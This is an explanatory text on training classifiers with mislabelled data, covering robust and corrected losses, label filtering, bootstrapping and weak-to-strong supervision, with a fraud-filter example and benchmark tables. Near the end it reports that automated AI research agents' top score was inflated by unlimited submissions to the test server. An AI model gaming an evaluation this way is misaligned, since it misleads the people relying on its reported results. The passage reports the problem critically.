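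The theorem concerns risk over the whole population, but training uses a finite set in which most messages have one label. Suppose 80 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. A filter that predicts every intended label with full confidence has an average absolute error of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 on the training set. A network that has memorised all 1,000 labels has an average error of zero, so it also scores better than the filter on absolute error. Olmin and Lindsten found that networks trained with robust losses overfit wrong labels, and they conclude that the robustness seen in practice does not follow from the theorem.

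The gradient gives a better explanation. As the earlier comparison of slopes showed, the gradient of 1 − p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy. The table shows the effect in the linear classifier with 900 correct labels, 100 wrong ones, one shared feature and a private feature for each message. It gives the pull on the weights as the classifier becomes more confident in the intended answers. A negative number means that the wrong labels pull harder than the correct ones.

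| Probability of the intended label | Net pull on shared weight, cross-entropy | Pull of a wrong label on its private weight, cross-entropy | Net pull on shared weight, 1 − p_y | Pull of a wrong label on its private weight, 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | −90 | 0.99 | 7.9 | 0.0099 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient from a wrong label grows as the classifier becomes more confident that the label is wrong. Under 1 − p_y, that gradient shrinks, and the shared pattern continues to outweigh the wrong labels by 9 to 1. Memorising the wrong labels would still lower the training loss, but it would take a great many steps.

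### Underfitting

The weak gradient also affects correct labels to which the model assigns low probability, such as the label "fraud" on a well-written fraud. The formula does not distinguish wrong labels from difficult examples.

At the start of training, almost every example looks improbable when there are many classes. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 with an 8-layer network and on CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer one. These are their average test accuracies over three runs:

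| Data | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean labels | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform noise | 69.7% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, clean labels | 77.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform noise | 47.8% | 7.3% |

Training with absolute error gains almost 15 points on noisy CIFAR-10, but the model hardly learns CIFAR-100, even with clean labels. A developer can recognise this failure when training accuracy stays far below the share of correct labels.

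### Generalised cross-entropy

In 2018 Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed a compromise called generalised cross-entropy, or GCE:

(1 − p_y^q) / q

The developer chooses q between 0 and 1. At q = 1, the formula is 1 − p_y. As q approaches zero, it becomes cross-entropy, because p_y^q is then close to 1 + q × ln p_y.

The slope of the formula with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q − 1), while that of cross-entropy is −1/p_y. The gradient of GCE is therefore p_y^q times the gradient of cross-entropy, and the push on the recorded class's score is

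p_y^q × (1 − p_y)

| p_y | Cross-entropy | GCE with q = 0.7 | 1 − p_y (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

At p_y = 0.01, the gradient of GCE with q = 0.7 is about four times as large as that of 1 − p_y and about a twenty-fifth as large as that of cross-entropy. The three losses are nearly the same on examples the model gets right with high confidence.

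GCE is not symmetric when q is below 1, but its sum over all labels is bounded. For three classes and q = 0.7, the sum is between 2.30 and 2.86, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper bound. Uniform noise can therefore distort the ranking of classifiers only by a limited amount.

GCE also keeps some information about probabilities. If the recorded labels have probabilities r, the outputs that minimise average GCE are proportional to r_k^(1/(1 − q)). With q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes about (0.81, 0.15, 0.04). A message that is certainly ordinary, but whose recorded labels have probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), gets a confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.6 under cross-entropy. If the network reached the minimiser exactly, a developer could undo the exaggeration by raising each output to the power 1 − q and rescaling. Real networks only approximate the minimiser,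 so she would have to check the result on fresh data.

### Other ways to combine robustness and learning

Symmetric cross-entropy, despite its name, is not a symmetric loss. It adds ordinary cross-entropy to a "reverse" version that swaps the roles of the prediction and the label. The reverse version contains the logarithm of zero, which developers replace with a fixed negative number, making this part of the loss a multiple of absolute error. The cross-entropy part helps the model keep learning, but it also pushes the model strongly toward labels to which it assigns low probability. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues with 40 percent uniform noise, symmetric cross-entropy raised accuracy from 69.7 to 87.9 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 47.8 to 48.4 percent on CIFAR-100.

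Normalisation makes any loss symmetric by dividing the penalty for the recorded label by the sum of the penalties for all labels. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the label "fraud", normalised cross-entropy is 1.609 / 3.507 = 0.46. The three possible penalties now add up to 1, but the loss can fall without any rise in p_y. If the recorded label is "ordinary", changing the probabilities from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) cuts the penalty from 0.20 to 0.08 because the denominator grows.

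Normalised cross-entropy learns poorly on its own. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.0 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 70.9 percent for cross-entropy. Active-passive losses address this by adding a second symmetric loss, so the sum is still symmetric. The active part only rewards a higher probability for the recorded class, while the passive part also directly penalises the probabilities of other classes. In the same comparison, combining normalised cross-entropy with absolute error, which also does badly alone, raised accuracy to 68.1 percent.

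Lemire Paquin and colleagues obtain symmetry by subtraction. They take the penalty for the recorded label and subtract the average penalty over all labels. For cross-entropy, this leaves

−z_y + (z_1 + ... + z_K)/K

which they call the multi-class unhinged loss. Its slopes are the same for every example, however confident the model is, so wrong labels don't gain influence late in training. It is also convex, and they proved that it is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. The main reason is that symmetry makes each penalty equal to a constant minus the sum of the others. If all the penalties are convex, each must then be concave as well, and only linear functions are both.

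A loss that keeps the same minimiser under noise is of little use if that minimiser is bad. On the ten points where cross-entropy failed, the unhinged loss adds up to −9w + 20w = 11w. Minimising it therefore makes w negative, which gets nine points wrong, and this would happen even if every label were correct. The loss also has no lower limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the scores before applying it. Their α-MAE mixes the unhinged loss with absolute error to control how quickly the gradient shrinks for improbable labels.

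Asymmetric losses relax the condition. They only require that, if one label is more common than any other for a message, the best report puts all its probability on that label. This is enough for noise tolerance whenever annotators record the intended label more often than any other. Wang and colleagues achieve it by changing the target of squared loss from 1 to a larger number a:

(1/K) × ((a − p_y)² + sum of p_k² over the other classes)

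At a = 1 the loss is ordinary squared loss, so if the recorded labels have probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the best report is also (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). At a = 2 the best report is about (0.87, 0.07, 0.07), and at a = 2.5 or above it is (1, 0, 0). Because the target is unreachable, extra confidence in the recorded label keeps lowering the loss on that label. With more noise, a must be larger for the best report to put all its probability on one class. For ten classes with 80 percent uniform noise, it must be at least 9. Wang and colleagues add this loss to normalised cross-entropy to form their joint asymmetric loss.

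### Recent results on images

Hu and Ma (2026) tested many of these losses and two of their own in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. Their losses combine a term that compares the recorded class with all the others together and a term that compares it with each of the others in turn. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs. The fifth column shows the version they call BQF.

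| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | GCE | Joint asymmetric loss | BQF | Gain of BQF over cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.4% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 58.1% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | 73.6% | 72.8% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 85.1% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 4.7 |
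| CIFAR-10N, worst of three labels | 61.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% | 81.8% | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 71.4% | 64.6% | 70.7% | 71.5% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 40.0% | 57.5% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-conditional | 41.8% | 41.9% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 41.9% | 58.0% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 10.1 |

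The newest losses give large gains under heavy noise and lose little on clean data. GCE is less dependable, since it loses almost 7 points on clean CIFAR-100 and gives no real benefit under 40 percent class-conditional noise. The majority-vote labels in CIFAR-10N, about 9 percent of which are wrong, are probably the closest match to a mail archive with 8 percent wrong labels. BQF gains 4.7 points on them. Hu and Ma's other loss, BEF, also made modest gains on larger collections with labels gathered from the web. It raised accuracy from 65.5 to 72.2 percent on part of WebVision and from 68.0 to 70.0 percent on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures.

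These comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage over well-run cross-entropy training. Wang and colleagues report accuracy after the last epoch, when a network trained with cross-entropy has had time to memorise wrong labels, and Hu and Ma's cross-entropy figures are almost identical to theirs. A developer who kept the model from the epoch with the best validation score would have a better baseline. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent uniform noise, their cross-entropy network reached 69.7 percent accuracy, more than 11 points above Hu and Ma's, and the network trained with their best loss scored 18.5 points higher still.

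The learning-rate schedule can even reverse the ranking of two losses. On CIFAR-100 with 40 percent class-conditional noise, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured accuracies of 45.5 percent for cross-entropy and 42.0 percent for α-MAE when the learning rate fell gradually during training. When they kept the rate constant until near the end and then divided it by ten, cross-entropy reached 49.1 percent and α-MAE 65.0 percent. Published figures for the same loss also differ widely. On CIFAR-10 with 80 percent uniform noise, GCE's accuracy is 26.3 percent in Hu and Ma's table, 39.9 percent in Lemire Paquin and colleagues', and 46.6 percent in Wang and colleagues'.

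Models trained with these losses can also still memorise wrong labels late in training. Hu and Ma plotted test accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 for GCE and for a combination of normalised cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss. Accuracy rose quickly with both, then levelled off or declined under several kinds of noise. The second loss meets the theoretical condition for noise tolerance, so the decline supports Olmin and Lindsten's view that the theorem does not prevent overfitting.

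### Fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model on example answers. The model predicts each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers normally apply cross-entropy to every token. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced cross-entropy with the formula for generalised cross-entropy, using exponents as high as 10. In most of their comparisons, they set the exponent to 1, which makes the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token in the example answer.

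The results depended on how well the model could already predict the examples. In the next table, mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, medicine scores are averages over ten, and puzzle scores are the percentage of exact answers. The puzzles use letters drawn with text characters, which Li and colleagues believe were absent from the models' earlier training.

| Task | Model | Average token probability before fine-tuning | Score before | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
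|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.5 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

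On two of the five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse after fine-tuning with cross-entropy than before. Using cross-entropy but ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave an average score of 38.16, slightly better than 1 − p. In tests on a smaller mathematics model, most of the harm came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. The advantage of 1 − p widened as the base model grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

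The failure on puzzles is expected from the gradient. At a token probability of 0.01, the gradient of 1 − p is about a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient, so the model barely learns the unfamiliar answers. Of the exponents Li and colleagues tried, 0.1 worked best on this task, and it makes the loss close to cross-entropy.

Li and colleagues describe improbable tokens in mathematics as acting like noise for a strong model, but the tokens may still be correct. A worked solution can phrase a step in many acceptable ways, and a model trained to imitate one wording may lose some of its ability without learning any mathematics. The experiments show that training on these tokens lowers scores, but they don't show how many of the tokens are wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that a model can be confident and mistaken, in which case a high average probability is a poor guide to which loss to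 use.

### Choosing a loss for noisy labels

Cross-entropy is the better default when the operator needs probabilities, when few labels are wrong, or when the model is learning something new. Stopping training when validation performance peaks gives some protection against memorisation, so she should try it before changing the loss.

A robust loss is worth testing if only the most probable class matters, the label errors are frequent and fairly evenly spread, and validation accuracy under cross-entropy falls late in training. Absolute error alone is reasonable only with few classes or a model that already predicts most labels well. With many classes and an untrained network, an active-passive or joint asymmetric loss is safer. Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) is easier to add to existing code, and if it underfits, the obvious fix is to lower q.

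The average probability that a model gives to the example answers is easy to measure and can help in choosing a loss for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' results favour 1 − p or a probability cut-off when this average is around 0.8, and cross-entropy when it is close to zero. Around 0.5, they suggest working on the data instead.

The operator should tune the step size and weight decay for both cross-entropy and any other loss she tries, then compare the two on messages that experts have relabelled. She should also check the results for rare classes separately, because a filter that ignores improbable labels can gain overall accuracy while missing more frauds. Annotators record 38 percent of the frauds in her archive as something else, so losing correct labels would do the most harm in that class.

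## Correcting for wrong labels with noise rates, filtering and model predictions

An operator can keep cross-entropy and still reduce the harm from wrong labels. She can use her audited noise rates to adjust the loss, remove or relabel suspicious messages, or replace some labels with the filter's predictions. These methods all work best when mistakes are random, and they can fail on well-written frauds that most annotators label as ordinary.

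### A loss that is right on average

Suppose annotators flag a share a of harmless messages as fraud and miss a share b of frauds. For a given prediction, let L_F and L_H be the cross-entropy for the labels "fraud" and "harmless". The operator wants two new penalties, A for messages recorded as fraud and B for messages recorded as harmless. Averaged over the annotators' mistakes, they should equal the penalty for the intended label:

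(1 − b) × A + b × B = L_F

a × A + (1 − a) × B = L_H

The solution is

A = ((1 − a) × L_F − b × L_H) / (1 − a − b)

B = ((1 − b) × L_H − a × L_F) / (1 − a − b)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proposed training on these penalties in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). The loss is unbiased, meaning its average on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on intended labels for every classifier, so it helps even when the model is restricted. On Long and Servedio's four examples, the average unbiased loss equals the logistic loss without noise, which approaches zero only for weights that classify all four correctly.

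More noise makes the average harder to estimate from a finite archive. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the model-complexity term grows by a factor of up to 2/(1 − a − b), which is 3.3 when both rates are 0.2 and 10 when both are 0.4. Keeping that term the same size at the higher rates takes about nine times as many messages.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes. Their backward correction multiplies the list of penalties by the inverse of the transition matrix T. With the matrix from the mail audit, a message recorded as fraud gets the penalty

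1.62 × L_fraud − 0.57 × L_ordinary − 0.05 × L_advertising

The label "fraud" counts for more than one message because it also has to stand in for frauds that annotators recorded as something else.

### Why the unbiased loss is unstable

Take two classes, flip rates of 0.2 in both directions, and a filter that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy is 0.105 for the recorded label and 2.303 for the other one, so the unbiased loss is

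(0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.303) / 0.6 = −0.63

Let s be the score difference ln(p_y / (1 − p_y)). The same loss can then be written as

−ln p_y − s/3

The first term cannot fall below zero, but the second falls without limit as the filter becomes more confident. The table includes the forward loss, which the next part explains.

| p_y | Cross-entropy | Unbiased loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
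| 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.137 | 1.580 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.035 | 1.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.627 | 0.301 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −1.522 | 0.231 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −3.070 | 0.223 |

In a large group of similar messages with conflicting labels, the extra terms partly cancel and the average loss is a sound estimate. A network that can tell every message apart avoids this cancellation, so it can keep raising the score of each recorded label, right or wrong, and each unit of score lowers the loss by at least a third of a unit. An average training loss well below zero is a clear sign of this, because the clean cross-entropy it is supposed to estimate cannot be negative.

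*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even if the original never is. This does little harm with zero-one loss, where a right answer has a corrected loss of −1/3 and a wrong one 4/3. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so subtracting a multiple of it causes the instability. For a linear classifier, the corrected logistic loss at least remains convex, because the extra term is linear in the score.

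### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the penalties alone and applies the noise to the filter's predictions:

forward loss = −ln(sum over i of p_i × T_iy)

In the example, the filter assigns probability 0.9 to the recorded label being the intended one. Annotators would then record this label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the forward loss is −ln 0.74 = 0.30.

Cross-entropy is lowest when these noised predictions match the probabilities of the recorded labels. If T is invertible, they match only when p equals the true probabilities q. The earlier example was a message with a 70 percent chance of being fraud that annotators usually record as ordinary. A filter trained with forward correction can predict 0.7 for fraud and still fit the recorded labels. After training, the developer removes the noise step and uses p directly.

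The guarantee is weaker than for the unbiased loss because it covers only the best possible predictor, which the model has to be flexible enough to represent. But the loss never goes below −ln 0.8 = 0.223 in the example. It also reduces the effect of labels that the model gives low probability, much as the robust losses do. At p_y = 0.01, the gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 0.029, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

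A network can still lower its forward loss by memorising the noisy labels. If every message has an obvious class, a filter that always predicts the intended label with full confidence has an average forward loss of 0.50, while a network that has memorised every label gets 0.223. *Label Noise* (2023) reports that networks overfit with forward-corrected losses. Because noisy labels imply a minimum achievable risk, it counters this by limiting how low the training loss may go. An operator can also use the minimum to detect overfitting, since a training loss clearly below 0.50 in this example means that the network is fitting individual mistakes.

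Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by changing labels in some classes to those of similar classes, such as from truck to car. The table gives test accuracy when 60 percent of the labels in the affected classes were wrong.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Backward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0% | 93.0% | 67.4% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
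| CIFAR-10, 32-layer network | 53.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 44-layer network | 17.1% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true noise matrix, forward correction recovers classes whose intended label is in the minority, which a symmetric loss cannot do. Patrini and colleagues attribute its lead over backward correction to numerical or optimisation problems, since both are optimal with unlimited data. Correction mattered much less under 20 percent uniform noise, where forward correction with the true matrix raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6 to 87.7 percent and backward correction reduced it to 83.0. The CIFAR experiments were each run only once, so a difference of one point is weak evidence.

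The matrices were estimated from anchor points, which can go wrong, as the CIFAR-100 result shows. If annotators record 60 percent of class A as class B, the pictures most often recorded as B belong to A. The method then uses A's row of the matrix as B's, and training with the correction does slightly worse than training without it.

### What a wrong rate does

In the earlier case, where annotators miss 40 percent of frauds and never make the opposite mistake, forward correction should divide the recorded fraud probability by 0.6. If the operator enters a miss rate of 20 percent, the correction divides by 0.8 instead. A message with a true fraud probability of 0.6 then gets an estimate of 0.45, and the filter delivers it. The filter now wrongly delivers messages with true probabilities from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still better than the range of 0.5 to 0.83 without any correction. If she enters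 60 percent, the filter flags every message with a true probability above 0.33.

Her audit put the rate between 26 and 52 percent. If annotators would label a message as fraud 30 percent of the time, its corrected probability of fraud is about 0.41 at the low end and 0.63 at the high end. She should therefore train once with each of these rates and check whether the decisions she cares about change.

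Overestimating the noise is especially risky with the unbiased loss. If both true rates are 0.1 and the developer enters 0.2 for each, the average penalty on cases that are certainly fraud becomes −ln p_y − s/6, which has no lower limit even with unlimited data.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck in using such methods, and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. Natarajan and colleagues offer a simpler alternative for an operator who needs only the more probable of two classes. She can weight frauds by (1 + b − a)/2 and harmless messages by (1 − b + a)/2, which are 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.3, and she can tune that single number by cross-validation. Even the true rates may not be the best setting. In *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), a different value gave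 higher test accuracy when the examples had many features, although the choice hardly mattered when they had few.

Even an accurate average noise rate is wrong for well-written frauds, because annotators record only 28 percent of them as fraud. With the audited matrix, forward correction raises the fraud probability of such a message from 0.28 to 0.44, but "ordinary" is still more probable at 0.53. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) writes the correction with a separate matrix T(x) for each message, which would solve the problem, but those matrices are unknown.

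### Removing or relabelling suspicious examples

Filtering methods try to identify which labels are wrong. Small-loss selection relies on the fact that networks tend to fit shared patterns before they fit individual wrong labels. Early in training, the developer ranks the examples by loss and drops those with the highest loss, usually about as many as there are wrong labels.

A network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its own errors. Co-teaching (2018) therefore trains two networks from different random starts, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on. DivideMix (2020) fits two bell curves to the losses to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. It replaces the labels that are probably wrong with the networks' predictions, so the networks can still train on those inputs.

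Such methods can appear to work well while ruining a rare class. At the mail audit's rates, 1,000 messages would include 80 wrong labels and 100 frauds. Half the frauds are well written, and annotators labelled 14 of those 50 as fraud, 33 as ordinary and 3 as advertising. A filter that has learned these proportions assigns a loss of 1.27 to the correct label "fraud" and 0.42 to the wrong label "ordinary".

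If the developer drops the 80 messages with the highest loss, 66 of them have wrong labels, but the other 14 are all the correctly labelled well-written frauds. Another 14 well-written frauds remain in the archive, all labelled "ordinary". Before the cleaning, the filter gave such messages a fraud probability of 0.28, so an operator with a threshold of 0.01 would have caught them. Afterwards, the probability falls to zero and she delivers them. A second network would not help, because both networks learn the same pattern from the same annotators.

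The developer can detect this using the audited messages. In the sample of 500, experts confirmed 31 labels of "fraud" and 429 labels of the other two classes. The procedure above would drop about 7 of the 31 and none of the 429. The developer should run this check before deleting anything, then compare how many expert-labelled frauds the filter catches with and without the cleaning. A separate deletion limit for each class offers some protection but doesn't find the frauds recorded as ordinary.

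Confident learning, by contrast, would flag none of the well-written frauds, because their predicted probabilities reach neither of its thresholds, about 0.92 for "ordinary" and 0.74 for "fraud". It would keep the 14 correct labels but miss all the wrong ones. Where only about half of its flags are right, as Northcutt and colleagues found, deleting every flagged example would remove roughly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

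*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) has each detector flag as many examples as there are wrong labels, then measures the share of wrong labels it misses. Each detector therefore flags one correct label for every wrong label it misses. In the mail example, the miss rate would be 14/80, or 17.5 percent. That figure does not show that all the false alarms are frauds, so an operator should also ask for the result by class.

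### Letting the model overrule its labels

Early stopping is the simplest way to rely on a model's own predictions, because it keeps the ones the model made before it memorised exceptions. Two other methods change the target that cross-entropy compares with the prediction.

Label smoothing moves a share s of the target from the recorded class to all K classes equally. With s = 0.1 and three classes, the target (0, 0, 1) becomes (0.033, 0.033, 0.933), so pushing a wrong label's probability all the way to 1 no longer reduces the loss. But smoothing also makes the reported probabilities less certain, which noisy labels already do. For two classes the loss becomes −ln p_y + (s/2) × (score difference), which is the unbiased loss for equal flip rates with the sign of the extra term reversed. Some researchers therefore use negative label smoothing, which sets s below zero. With flip rates of 0.2,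 the corresponding target is 4/3 for the recorded class and −1/3 for the other.

Bootstrapping mixes the recorded label with the model's current prediction:

target = (1 − α) × recorded label + α × prediction

The hard version uses only the model's most probable class. Suppose a fraud carries the label "ordinary", and the filter gives the probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). Cross-entropy has slopes of (−0.8, 0.1, 0.7), so training lowers the fraud score. With α = 0.75, the target is (0.25, 0, 0.75) and the slopes are (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05), so training raises the fraud score slightly, despite the label.

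The same mechanism works against a correct label when the filter is wrong. Suppose a well-written fraud is correctly labelled "fraud" and the model's probabilities are (0.66, 0.06, 0.28). With α = 0.75, the target is (0.75, 0, 0.25), so training lowers the fraud score from 0.28 towards 0.25. Model predictions also can't correct a mistake that most annotators make if the model has learned it. In the CIFAR-10 test by Patrini and colleagues, with 60 percent of some classes mislabelled, hard bootstrapping reached 54.7 percent accuracy, compared with 53.6 percent for cross-entropy and 87.6 percent for forward correction with the true noise rates.

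### A strong model with a weak teacher

Bootstrapping helps more when the model has already learned the task in earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small model in place of a human supervisor to investigate how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

The procedure has three parts. They trained a weak model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a strong model on those labels. Finally, they trained the same strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

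PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

In an ImageNet experiment, the weak model classified 56.6 percent of pictures correctly, a student trained on its labels 64.2 percent, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9 percent. Training on the weak model's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the weak model and the student trained on correct labels, a PGR of 0.42.

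Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the strongest trained with up to ten million times as much computation as the weakest. On 22 language tasks, plain training with the weakest teacher and the strongest student recovered about 25 percent of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. They point out that this is the same as hard bootstrapping. They raised α to 0.75 for the largest students over the first fifth of training, and the median PGR rose to nearly 0.8.

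The method did not work everywhere. When the gap between teacher and student was small, the confidence term made results slightly worse. Plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the data for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The confidence term also set its cut-off so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited the paper's balanced tasks. An operator whose archive is one-tenth fraud would have to change that cut-off.

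The students did learn their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest accuracy would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping at the point chosen with weak labels. However, finding the point of highest accuracy required correct labels.

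Burns and colleagues also created sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. When the errors were random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the student could easily predict the errors from features of the examples, it was barely more accurate than its labels. In an extreme test, they wrote the weak label into the question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

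These results matter more for the mail filter than the headline figure of 80 percent. A weak model's errors are systematic because it fails on the examples that are hard for it, just as annotators fail on well-written frauds. Standard remedies such as generalised cross-entropy and stronger weight decay gave no improvement over cross-entropy. Keeping only the labels with the highest teacher confidence helped when about 60 percent of labels were right, but not at 70 to 80 percent.

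### Later results and criticism

Later theory suggests a limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student, and recommends against long training on weak labels. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimate, so the error need not disappear as the data grow. This agrees with the filter that learns the annotators' probabilities. Burns and colleagues' success depended on brief training and on what the student already knew.

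In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out a weak teacher's wrong answers can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. They improve the questions as well as the labels, and report a PGR of up to 100 percent for some models on mathematics. *Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the problem as deciding which labels to trust, and cites evidence that confident mistakes do more damage when the student faces examples unlike those in training.

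The largest reported gain comes from an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Several of the agents' methods recombine the remedies above. One scored 0.78 by estimating error rates that depend on each example and combining them with the strong model's predictions. Another scored 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose weak labels fitted the strong model's internal representation. A third scored 0.62 by smoothing the labels of examples that were hard for the model to learn.

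The 0.97 probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit answers to the test server as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a fairer check, in which the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried the method that uses example-dependent error rates on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from random variation. They suspect that the signal they drew from the base model was too weak. A developer can't yet assume that any of these methods will work on her own data.

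### Comparing the remedies on human mistakes

Artificial noise favours methods whose assumptions match how researchers generated it, so labels from real annotators make a better test. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares nine methods on CIFAR-100N, whose labels come from crowd workers. These are some of the test accuracies, averaged over five runs.

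| Method | Accuracy at the best epoch |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.5% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 56.7% |
| Forward correction | 57.0% |
| Peer loss | 57.6% |
| Negative label smoothing | 58.6% |
| Cross-entropy variant with absolute error | 61.8% |
| ANTIDOTE (the paper's own loss) | 62.2% |

Taking each method's best epoch gives all of them, including cross-entropy, ideal early stopping, so this comparison is fairer than one at the end of training. Forward correction then beats cross-entropy by only 1.5 points, far less than on artificial noise with a known matrix. Hu and Ma measured 49.7 percent for cross-entropy on the same data at the end of training. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the figures suggest that stopping at the right time helps more than correcting with an estimated matrix. The researchers who ran the test also proposed the loss that scored best, and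 its lead over the runner-up is small.

The comparison leaves out sample selection. *FNBench* (2025) includes it, but for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Co-teaching, a sample selection method, did better on human labels than most other methods designed for noise, but general federated methods that don't treat noise specially were often even more robust. It is uncertain whether this holds when all the data are in one place, but the result is a good reason to include plain cross-entropy with early stopping in any test.

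### When better labels are worth the money

Patrini and colleagues directly compare correcting labels with buying better ones. They use Clothing1M, which has a million pictures with noisy labels and another 50,000 training pictures with clean ones.

| Training data and loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels, cross-entropy | 68.9% |
| 1 million noisy labels, backward correction | 69.1% |
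| 1 million noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
| 50,000 clean labels, cross-entropy | 75.2% |
| Forward correction on the noisy labels, then the clean ones | 80.4% |

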